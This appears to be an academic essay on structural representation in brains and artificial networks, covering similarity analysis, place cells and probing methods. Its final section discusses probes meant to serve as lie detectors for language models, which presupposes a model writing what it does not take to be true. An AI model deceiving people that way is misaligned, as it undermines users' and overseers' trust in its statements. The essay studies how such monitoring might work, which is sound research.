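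Artiga treats a positive result of such a test as evidence that a system uses a correspondence, not as a definition of use. Yetman objects to tying representation to success. A traveller who reads a map of Toronto with a reversed compass will fail reliably, but the map is still a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, which persists through small changes in the surroundings. The example is persuasive, but partly because the map has a maker and other users who can read it properly. A pattern in a rat's brain has neither, so if it never helped the rat do better, there would be less reason to call it a map.

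### Ramsey's demand that a representation do representational work

A theory can give a state content without showing that the state works as a representation. In 2007 William Ramsey challenged philosophers to show both, and called this the job description challenge. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, illustrates it with the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger:

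*P*(trigger pulled | pin touching cartridge) > *P*(trigger pulled)

Gunsmiths include the firing pin because its position depends on the trigger, so on an account like Dretske's it seems to have the job of indicating what the trigger has done. But the pin only passes on a push. Ramsey thought detectors in general work the same way. A detector is a state that a certain condition reliably causes and that brings about a suitable response, and he thought that calling it a representation adds nothing to the causal explanation.

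Maps seemed to have a clearer representational role than detectors. A traveller can use a map in place of a city to plan a route before arriving. If some brain states work as maps do, they have a recognisable representational role too. This is a large part of the appeal of structural accounts, and it depends on a real difference between maps and detectors.

### Whether detectors are structural representations too

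Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that detectors and structural representations do not differ in kind. A car's fuel gauge has many positions and its oil light only two, but both measure something, the oil light more crudely. Greg Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro reached the same conclusion in 2020 with a row of spring scales. One spring stretches by a centimetre for each gram added, the next for every two grams, the next for every four, and so on, until the last spring moves only when the load reaches 100 kg. The early springs in the row clearly correspond in structure to the weights they measure, and the last is an on–off detector. Nirshberg and Shapiro found no point in the row at which the correspondence stops, so they concluded that detectors are the limiting case of structural representations.

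Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had offered two ways to tell them apart. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room warms, so the order of its shapes matches the order of the temperatures. If its shape at 33° came to resemble its shape at 17° more than its shape at 34°, the thermostat would still work as before, as long as each shape occurred at the right temperature and set the furnace correctly. Like controller A, it doesn't depend on the order, whereas a map becomes useless if its towns are reshuffled.

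The other difference between detectors and structural representations is in what controls behaviour. Detectors react to what is present, much as someone who has walked a route many times turns left at the church because the church is there. A structural representation can guide behaviour when the things it represents are absent. A stranger with satellite navigation relies on the device's predictions, and can use it at home to plan a trip for next year.

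Nirshberg and Shapiro replied that the reshuffled strip still resembles temperature to anyone who has the right key. If its shapes control the furnace correctly, some relation among them must match the order of the temperatures. That is true, but all 24 assignments of voltages also preserve order under some relation. The existence of such a relation does not show that anything in the thermostat responds to it.

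Facchin identifies a relation that is harder to dismiss, a structural match over time between a detector and its target. Suppose a detector controls a furnace, and the temperature goes from 10 to 30 to 20 °C. The detector must pass through the matching states in the same order and after the same intervals, or at some moment it will be in the wrong state and the furnace will switch on or off at the wrong time. Every detector has such a match with its target and depends on it to succeed. Facchin concludes that anything that relies on a detector exploits a structural similarity.

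One difficulty with this argument is that the right order follows automatically if each state occurs when its temperature does. Nobody can disturb the order while keeping every state correct, so Woodward's requirement that an intervention change one variable alone can't be met. No experiment could therefore show that the thermostat's success depends on the order rather than on the separate links between states and temperatures. An ordinary thermostat also doesn't compare its present state with an earlier one. Facchin anticipated the claim that the separate links alone explain the success, and answered that these links are themselves a kind of structural similarity. But a system can depend on something that guarantees a structural match without responding to the match itself.

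### The smoke alarm that remembers

Facchin also tested a stricter account, which Gładziejewski had proposed on his own. On this account, a structural representation must resemble its target in structure, guide action through that resemblance, be able to work without causal contact with the target, and belong to a system that can detect the representation's errors. Facchin argues that quite simple devices meet all four conditions. One is a robot that found a reward at the end of a T-shaped maze. Its network compared the sensory states it received with those it expected from its other senses and its movements, and the differences drove the robot's motors.

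Another is an imaginary smoke alarm. In the building where it hangs, fires leave heavy fumes that stay near the floor, out of reach of the sensor on the ceiling. The alarm should go on ringing until the fumes have cleared, so an engineer adds a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge:

1. Smoke from the fire closes a switch, which sounds the alarm and charges the capacitor.
2. The longer the fire burns, the more charge the capacitor stores and the more fumes gather on the floor.
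3. When the fire is out, the switch opens, and the stored charge keeps the alarm ringing for a time that depends on how much there is.
4. A timer silences the alarm if a heat-sensitive strip does not confirm within a set period that there was a fire.

The amount of charge corresponds to the amount of fumes, even though the device has no contact with the fumes, and the timer corrects false alarms. But Facchin says the capacitor works only as a battery. If the capacitor is not a representation, meeting the four conditions is not enough to make something a representation, and structural accounts fail Ramsey's challenge just as detector accounts do.

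A defender could instead accept that the alarm contains a very simple structural representation. Facchin objects that the timer does not change how the capacitor works, so adding it could hardly turn the capacitor into a representation. But the capacitor seems a fair candidate even without the timer. Its charge has to fall gradually as the fumes disperse, and the alarm stops at the right time only if the two processes keep pace. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski described a structural representation in similar terms, as an internal process that unfolds in the way the events outside do. The disagreement then depends on whether one finds it absurd for a capacitor to represent anything, and Facchin grants that the argument relies on intuition here.

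Facchin argues that success is not a reliable guide either. A gun becomes less reliable as its firing pin's position corresponds less to the trigger's, yet nobody thinks that guns represent. Conversely, some research suggests that being too optimistic about the future helps people, though their beliefs are certainly representations. Facchin replies to the worry that Ramsey's challenge asks too much by arguing that states that stand for numbers in a system that computes with them may meet it, even if detectors and maps in the head both fail.

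### Several things that "use" can mean

According to Artiga, the two sides are probably talking past each other, because they mean different things by "using a structure". Artiga sets out five readings of the phrase, each adding a condition to the one above it in the table.

| What the system must do | A mechanism that seems to do it |
|---|---|
| Use each vehicle, where the correspondence explains why the vehicle occurs at the right time | A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a hunting bat's ultrasound is present |
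| Use relations among vehicles to deal with relations among things | A bee that has learned to connect yellow with nectar |
| Contain a part that responds to the relation itself | Cells that react when two other cells fire together, which may signal that one object is both round and yellow |
| Carry out various mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that compares its present view with a stored view of the place where it found food |
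| Work without current input from the things represented | A rat that runs through a route in its brain before taking it |

Morgan and the other critics are right on the reading in the top row. The cricket's cell might fire 50 times as fast when on as when off. But if a drug raised that ratio to 100, and the cell still switched on at the right moments, the cricket would escape as often as before. The relation between the two firing rates therefore makes no difference to how often the cricket escapes, so the cell fails the condition in the second row.

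The bee meets the condition that the resemblance be used. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and the bees there learn to associate pink with nectar. Bees beside a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar. The association in the sunflower bees' brains matches a lasting connection between colour and food. When the paint comes off, the garden bees lose their guide to nectar, while the sunflower bees keep theirs.

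A brain area can be laid out like a map and still fail the condition that the resemblance be used. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. But the brain may have this layout only because short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells without changing what they respond to or connect with would not harm vision, and the brain would not be using the layout.

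Artiga doubts that any of these readings gives defenders what they want. Detectors, or pairs of detectors joined together as in the bee, satisfy the looser readings. The stricter readings exclude detectors, but their extra conditions, rather than structural resemblance, may be what makes the remaining cases convincing. A rat that plans a route it is not yet running is a convincing case of representation because it deals with something absent, and it would be convincing whatever the role of structure. The extra conditions can also be met separately. The body's daily clock can keep time for days without light, although it is arguably a detector.

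This argument concerns what makes a state a representation, and Artiga sets aside the question of what gives a state its content. A critic could accept the argument and still hold that when a system uses relations among its vehicles, those relations help determine what each vehicle stands for. Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations are analog representations, like liquid thermometers and clocks with hands. A liquid thermometer reacts to temperature and also shows it by the height of a column, so one device can be both a detector and a structural representation.

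### Whether all content needs structure, or only some

Williams reports names for two positions that are easy to confuse. Strong structuralism is the view that structural correspondence is the only relation that can give a state content. Moderate structuralism is the view that structural correspondence can give a state content in some cases, while correlation or something else does in others.

The monkeys' alarm calls are a problem for the strong view. Shea supposed that the calls' pitches matched the heights of the predators they warn of, with higher calls for taller predators. The match would be an accident, because the monkeys respond to each call separately and not to differences in pitch. So if the calls represent predators, they do so without the monkeys using the structural resemblance. Nirshberg and Shapiro agreed about the set of calls, but argued that each single call still corresponds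 to its predator, since it occurs when the predator is there and not otherwise.

Thought and language may include further exceptions. According to the commentary *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Shea holds that predication, as in thinking that a cow is brown, is not structural representation. The parts of such a thought combine in the same general way whatever the thought is about, whereas the spacing of dots on a map has a meaning specific to maps. In *Madness Rather Than Method*, Miłkowski also rejects Gładziejewski's claim that only structural representations are genuine, although the two had defended the importance of such representations together. Miłkowski recommends a more pluralist account.

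Strong structuralism thus has a problem on either reading of its requirement. If an on–off cell corresponds structurally to whatever switches it on, then anything that carries information meets the requirement, and the requirement rules nothing out. If the system has to use relations among its vehicles, the requirement does rule things out, but the alarm calls are a counterexample. Moderate structuralism avoids this problem, and it leaves Reid's case open because the answer depends on how the feelings are used. Someone who can tell that wood is softer than steel by comparing how hard each presses back is using the order of the feelings, whereas someone who has only learned a separate response to each feeling is not, even if the feelings have the same order.

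## Measured similarity in human judgement and in the brain

Reid examined feelings one at a time, but finding a structural match takes many comparisons. Psychologists have made such comparisons for decades, and neuroscientists now make them with recordings of brain activity.

### The shapes of American states

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to rank all 105 pairs of 15 US states by how similar the two states were in shape. In one condition people saw outline drawings of the states, and in the other they saw only the names. Tversky (1979) reports that the judgements people made from names closely resembled those they made from drawings. The printed names contain no information about the states' shapes, so people must have relied on something they remembered about the shapes.

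Shepard and Chipman called structural resemblance second-order isomorphism. In their example, "the internal representation for a square need not itself be square", but it should function more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They also thought that a copy of the square in the head would only postpone the work of recognising it. Descartes had made a similar point about eyes within the brain.

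The experiment does not show what people remembered. One person might call up a picture of Colorado and another might recall the sentence "Colorado is a rectangle", and both could give the same ranking. A match that an experimenter finds among the judgements may also play no part in producing them. *Second order isomorphism* raises a related objection, that the usual reading of Shepard and Chipman's idea makes internal representations static. It proposes giving the internal relations an active role, so that a system could use them to solve analogies, which is close to requiring that the system use the match.

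### Comparing tables of differences

Comparing a brain with anything else raises a practical problem. A scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, an electrode records single cells, and a computer model has units of its own. Nobody knows which block corresponds to which cell or unit. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, avoided the problem by comparing differences between patterns instead of the patterns themselves. The method has four steps:

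1. Present a set of items, and record the pattern of activity that each one produces.
2. Calculate how much the patterns differ for every pair of items, and put the results in a table.
3. Make a second table for the same pairs from physical measurements, people's judgements, another brain or a model.
4. Correlate the two tables.

Suppose a person presses a finger on wax, wood, brass and steel, whose hardnesses on some scale are 1, 2, 4 and 8. An experimenter records two brain cells. They fire 10 and 40 times a second for wax, 13 and 36 for wood, 18 and 24 for brass, and 26 and 9 for steel. The distance between two patterns follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For wax and wood it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Four items make six pairs:

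| Pair | Difference in hardness | Rank | Distance between patterns | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax and wood | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Wood and brass | 2 | 2 | 13.0 | 2 |
| Wax and brass | 3 | 3 | 17.9 | 4 |
| Brass and steel | 4 | 4 | 17.0 | 3 |
| Wood and steel | 6 | 5 | 30.0 | 5 |
| Wax and steel | 7 | 6 | 34.9 | 6 |

The rankings differ only in the order of two pairs. Spearman's formula for the correlation between rankings, where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs, gives

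1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94.

To test how easily chance could produce a correlation this high, the experimenter shuffles the names of the materials in one table and recalculates the correlation for each of the 24 possible assignments. Only the true assignment gives a correlation this high, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. Real studies use many more items. Correlation ignores overall scale, so *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* can introduce the method by comparing the layout of Madison, Wisconsin, with that of the much larger São Paulo.

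No cell in this example is hard, and one even slows down as hardness increases, yet the structures match well. But the match does not settle what the cells represent. If the hardnesses were 8, 7, 5 and 1, making wax the hardest material and steel the softest, the table of differences would be the same, and the cells would match it just as well. Brass and steel also feel colder than wax and wood, so cells that responded to cold might produce a similar table. An experimenter can check for this by adding a table of temperature differences and testing which table predicts the brain's better, but there may always be another property that nobody thought to include.

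### What distances add to information

Brain activity can carry information about colours without reflecting how similar they look. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a study in which Brouwer and Heeger scanned people looking at colours. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes, different colours produced patterns distinct enough to tell apart. But the distances between these patterns did not match perceived similarity, in which orange lies between red and yellow. The distances in V4, an area further along, did match it, so V4 has a structural resemblance to perceived colour that V1 lacks.

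The finding does not show that any later process in the brain compares distances in V4. Baker and colleagues distinguish information in a usable format from information that a system actually uses. In their example, the brain of a rat in a maze carries details of the walls' texture. These details may be easy to read from its brain activity, but they make no difference to its search for food.

*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* reports that patterns of brain activity often track perceived similarity in other senses too. But this finding does not compare either brain activity or experience with the properties of external objects. In a study described by Kriegeskorte and Kievit, Op de Beeck and colleagues made that comparison by showing monkeys shapes that varied along known dimensions. Both the monkeys' judgements and the activity of cells in their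 inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, reflected those dimensions.

Researchers can also compare species this way, although no one can pair a human brain cell with a monkey's. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte and others used pictures of animate and inanimate things to compare brain scans of people with recordings from single cells in monkeys. The tables for the inferior temporal cortex were very similar. However, people's spoken or written judgements need not match their own brain activity as closely. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that both human judgements and this brain area separate animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but that the judgements also emphasise whether something is human or non-human and natural or man-made. Anyone describing the structure of a person's representations must therefore say which states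 they mean.

### Scenes and sentences

Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of Shepard and Chipman's comparison of names with drawings. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, they asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. In another session, the same people arranged 100 sentences describing the photographs. Each sentence appeared as an asterisk until the person selected it. The sessions were at least a week apart, and their order varied.

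When the researchers averaged the tables across people, the one for photographs and the one for sentences had a correlation of 0.781. When they compared individuals' tables, the correlation was only 0.161, though this was still far more than chance would produce. Averaging explains much of the gap, because it cancels what is peculiar to each person. If any two people's tables correlate at *r*, the averages for two groups of *k* people correlate at

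*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.161 and *k* = 63, this is about 0.92. A strong match between averages therefore does not show that any one person has closely matching structures for pictures and sentences, and representations belong to individuals. But correlations between tables of distances tend to look small because, as Thornton shows in *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small*, they grow with the square of the correlation between the underlying dimensions. By that rule, two series that correlate at 0.5 would give tables that correlate at about 0.25.

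Simkova and colleagues then examined brain scans of eight other people looking at the same photographs. They used weighted combinations of the 63 people's tables to predict the differences between brain patterns. The predictions were best in the middle and higher visual areas, where the correlation reached 0.363 for arrangements of photographs and 0.353 for arrangements of sentences. The sentence arrangements still predicted visual activity when the researchers used only first sessions, before the people arranging sentences had seen the photographs.

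This suggests that sentences and scenes share a structure, as Simkova and colleagues conclude, but that structure could have several explanations. Readers may have imagined the scenes, or they may have sorted the sentences by broad subject, such as people, animals, indoor scenes and landscapes, which would also separate many of the photographs. Nobody altered activity in the visual areas to see whether the arrangement of sentences changed, so the study does not show that people used those areas to judge the sentences.

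### Place cells and the planning of routes

Place cells are a better test of whether a brain uses a structural match, because an animal's movements can succeed or fail. Williams explains that the cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so they often fire together. The pattern of joint activity therefore mirrors which places are near one another. The cells do not form a map on the surface of the hippocampus, the brain region that contains them, and two neighbouring cells may respond to places that are far apart.

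Williams cites several models in which an animal finds the shortest route by running this network without current sensory input. A simple method is to let activity spread from the goal. Suppose a rat at A can reach food at D either through E, or through B and then C. The cell for D starts with an activity of 1, and each cell passes half of its activity to each neighbour. The cells for E and C then receive ½, and the cell for B receives ¼. The rat compares the cells for E and B, the two places next to it, and takes the shorter route through E because that cell is more active. Now suppose an extra connection links the cells for B and D, although a wall separates the two places. The cell for B also receives ½, so the rat may go to B and find its way blocked. The rat in this model succeeds because the connections between its cells match the paths between places, so the model meets the condition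 of use, though this does not establish whether real rats plan this way.

Places close together often share landmarks, so brain patterns that seem to reflect distance may only reflect similar appearance. *Distributed cognitive maps reflecting real distances between places and views* describes a study that separated the two. The researchers compared human brain patterns for 32 combinations of place, view and heading, and tested whether physical distances predicted the differences between patterns after allowing for visual texture and shared landmarks. They concluded that the patterns do reflect real distances. Like the colour studies, this study establishes a match but doesn't show what the brain does with it.

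Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, made place cells fire in the wrong place. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual-reality track with their heads held still. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. The researchers had modified cells in the hippocampus so that they glowed when active and fired when a laser hit them. They recorded about 600 cells in each session, and about 27% of these fired most in a particular part of the track. Then, as a mouse crossed the middle of the track, the researchers activated cells that normally fired most in the reward zone.

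The mice licked more at that point, although they had not yet reached the reward zone. On average, only about 15 of the reward-zone cells responded to the laser. Activating cells for the start of the track did not increase licking, and neither did activating a larger number of cells with no preferred place, so a general rise in brain activity does not explain the effect. After the researchers activated the start-zone cells, the mice more often ran past the reward zone, as if they thought they were further back than they were.

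This is good evidence that a mouse's brain uses the link between these cells and particular places. It also looks like a case of misrepresentation, since cells for the reward zone fire in the middle of the track and the mouse behaves as if it were in the reward zone. Hardly anyone would say that the cells represent "the reward zone or a laser", even though the laser is now among the causes of their activity. Even so, detectors could explain the extra licking. If activity in the reward-zone cells simply triggers licking, activating them early would cause early licking, whatever their relations to other place cells. The overshooting is harder to explain this way because it came after the laser had stopped, but start-zone cells are normally active while a mouse is running fast, which leaves some room for that explanation.

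To test the structure itself, an experimenter would have to change relations among the cells, as in the experiment that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined. Robinson and colleagues saw something like this as a side effect of the stimulation. Many cells changed their preferred places afterwards, and the cells as a group shifted towards the middle of the track. The larger the shift away from the reward zone, the more the mice's licking there declined. But the shift accounted for only about 12% of the variation between sessions, and the researchers did not control it separately, so something else may have caused both changes.

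A rat that plans a route must also be able to activate cells for places other than the one it is in. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) linked rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual arena. The rats learned to steer themselves or an object to a goal solely by activating and sustaining the pattern for a remote place. So a rat can produce a place's pattern without being there, which a simple detector of its present location could not do. But the researchers' equipment turned the pattern into movement, and the rat's own brain may use such patterns differently.

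### Maps on the surface of the cortex

In the primary visual cortex, unlike in the hippocampus, cells near each other respond to things near each other in the scene. This arrangement, called a retinotopic map, is therefore the closest thing in the brain to the images that Descartes' opponents believed in.

The map in the visual cortex is still a poor picture of the scene. Each half of the scene activates the opposite side of the brain, and the centre of gaze takes up far more cortex than an equal area at the edge of vision. A ring of light around the point where someone is looking therefore activates a band of cells on each side of the brain rather than a ring. The map mostly preserves which points in the scene are next to each other.

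Artiga's suggestion that the layout of cells across the cortex merely shortens connections is plausible. For example, a cell that detects an edge by comparing neighbouring points in the scene depends on which cells send it signals, not on where those cells are. The brain may therefore use relations between points in the scene, but through connections among cells rather than distances across the cortex. The layout could still matter while a brain is developing, if cells influence their neighbours and so help the right connections to form.

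Representational similarity analysis also ignores this layout. It calculates distances with Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the same result whatever order the cells are in, so swapping the positions of the two cells in the finger example would leave all six distances unchanged. A match found with this method is therefore no evidence of a picture in the brain.

This matters for the dispute about whether people think in images. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that picture-like representations could explain mental imagery only if they had a certain kind of first-order isomorphism with real displays. *Depicting second-order isomorphism and "depictive" representations* (2003) asks whether a second-order match might help explain the visual nature of imagery instead. If it does, the people who ranked states from their names could have been comparing images of them, even if no active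 region of their cortex was shaped like a state.

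## What probes of network states show

A table of similarities compares all the patterns in a set at once. Researchers who study artificial networks often ask a narrower question, such as whether a layer carries information about which words are nouns. To answer it, they usually train a probe, a small model that learns to predict a property from the network's activations.

### Reading a label off an activation

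Yetman gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, a researcher would:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run many sentences through it, recording the first layer's activation for each one together with the correct label, "English" or "French".
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activation alone.
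4. Test the classifier on activations from new sentences.

The simplest classifier, called a linear probe, computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation and *W* and *b* belong to the probe, not the network. For each label, the probe multiplies the numbers in the activation by its weights, then adds the products and *b* to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the activation is (0.5, 1.5), the weights are (2, −1) for English and (−1, 1) for French, and *b* is zero. The scores are −0.5 and 1, so the probability of French is *e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*^−0.5) ≈ 0.82. A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of its own between the activation and the scores.

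The reason a successful probe is evidence comes from information theory. The mutual information between a state *R* and a property *z* is

*I*(*R*; *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*).

The entropy *H*(*z*) measures the uncertainty about *z* before anyone looks at the state, and *H*(*z* | *R*) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes-or-no property with probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is 1 bit if half the sentences are French. Suppose the probe is right on 90% of new sentences. Someone who saw only its answers wouldn't know which 10% were wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of at most 0.47 bits per sentence. The probe's answer depends only on the activation, so the activation must carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the language. If it carried none, no probe could beat 50% on new sentences except by luck.

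A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child following the clues in a scavenger hunt. An adult can surely follow any clues the child can, and may also follow some that the child can't. Yetman therefore recommends trying many kinds of probe, and treats the failure of all of them as strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is missing.

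### Information the input already had

A network computes an activation from its input *x*, so the activation cannot carry more information about a property of the input than the input itself did:

*I*(*R*; *z*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *z*)

Baker and colleagues point out that processing can at best preserve information and usually destroys some. The signals leaving the eye carry all the information about an object's identity that the rest of the visual system gets from a glance. If carrying information were enough for representation, the pixels of a photograph would represent a dog at least as well as any layer of a network that recognises dogs.

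Baker and colleagues sort the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so that the state affects what happens later. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. But when they polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some people said they thought about representation at Level 3 and published at Level 2, and nobody said the reverse.

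Any successful probe establishes Level 1. A linear probe is the standard test for Level 2, on the assumption that a later layer or brain area can easily compute a weighted sum. For example, the greenhouse thermometer's voltage carries 2 bits about four equally likely temperatures whether 1 to 4 volts correspond to 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C or to the scrambled order 30, 10, 40 and 20 °C, because each voltage corresponds to exactly one temperature. A linear probe predicts the temperature as *w* × voltage + *b*. With the ordered voltages it is always right, with *w* = 10 and *b* = 0. With the scrambled ones the best-fitting line is flat, and the probe predicts 25 °C every time. A classifier that treats the four temperatures as unrelated labels identifies the temperature correctly in both cases.

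A linear probe for a quantity succeeds only if the states have some structural resemblance to that quantity. A classifier requires much less, because it works whenever activations for different labels fall in regions it can separate. Most well-known probing results concern labels, so they provide little evidence about resemblance.

The assumption about what a system can use may also be wrong. Controller A, which has a separate switch for each voltage, works with the scrambled version. Baker and colleagues note that a person's retina could count as representing objects in a format that person can use, because their brain contains the right decoder, much as an encrypted file is usable to someone with the key. The later layers of a trained network, however, have fixed weights, which may cancel out the differences that a simple probe reads. The network may therefore be unable to exploit the information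 even when the probe succeeds, although Yetman infers from the probe's success that it can.

### How much the probe learns for itself

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to check for this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

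| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

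Others have criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. A model that only memorises each word's tag would therefore do best on the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than randomness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself for the answer. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite.

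*Probing via Prompting* traces the conflict to the assumption that a state cannot encode random tags. That assumption is wrong by the definition of mutual information. If an activation determines which word is present, and each word has one tag, the activation also determines the tag, however arbitrary the tag is. A control task therefore does not show what information is absent. Selectivity compares how easily a probe can extract the real property and an arbitrary one, so it concerns format and belongs at Level 2.

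Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else about the states does. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

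That result rules out position as the whole explanation, but not every other property that happens to accompany success. A control task excludes only the shortcut built into it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes beyond this evidence when it takes high selectivity to indicate that a state "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Properties a network does not need

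Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks need the properties that probes find in them. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others were trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

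In one type of network, a probe identified the tense of 82.8% of sentences after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when the probe identified whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. Much of this information came from word embeddings, ready-made lists of numbers for words, which the networks started with. When the networks started from random numbers instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% with either kind of training. This was still better than chance, but no higher when tense could have been useful.

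Ravichander and colleagues then built a task in which they knew exactly which information the answer depended on. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a network may retain information the task doesn't require simply because it has spare capacity.

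In Baker and colleagues' terms, these states carry information in an easily decoded format, but that is not evidence of Level 3. As Ravichander and colleagues point out, a negative result can be more informative, because a network cannot rely on information that its states do not carry. Given Yetman's scavenger hunt, though, several different probes would have to fail to show that the information is absent.

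Ravichander and colleagues used small networks of an older design, but their argument does not depend on the design. It is harder to apply to a current language model, which learns to predict all kinds of text, because almost any property of a sentence will sometimes help predict the next word. Researchers can rarely be sure that a property was useless in training, so they have to find out whether the model uses it in a given case.

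### Probes for truth

If a probe could detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true, regardless of what the model writes, it would work as a lie detector. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of building such a probe on LLaMA 30b. The first method trains probes on simple statements labelled true or false, on topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. When that topic was scientific facts, probes of three late layers classified 81% to 83% of the statements correctly.

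Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. If negation had changed none of a probe's answers, every answer that had been right would have become wrong, and accuracy would have been about 18%. Negation seems to have changed only some of the answers. They then trained new probes, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but these still scored only 53% to 60% on the negated facts.

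Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that correlates with truth in the training data. Candidates included being true and containing no negation, being commonly believed, and being easy to verify online. Better data could exclude some of these but, they argued, not all. People can confidently label only fairly uncontroversial statements, and among these, truth and common belief nearly coincide. A probe trained on them may therefore fail on the disputed questions for which a lie detector would be most useful.

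The second method, contrast-consistent search, does without labels. It takes a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains a probe *p* to make the following quantity small:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met both requirements well but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In one layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving an average of 0.990 to sentences without a negation and 0.012 to those with one, although only about half of each were true.

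A larger or more varied set of sentences might prevent that failure, but consistency still could not distinguish truth from the many other properties that satisfy the rules of probability. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to one.

Yetman replies that a successful probe shows that a state carries information about truth, even if it does so through something correlated with truth. Cells in the visual cortex likewise carry information about objects by responding to patterns on the retina. Yetman is right about information, but this leaves open whether the state represents truth or only what correlates with it. The examples of cows, horses and retinal patterns raised the same problem for causal theories.

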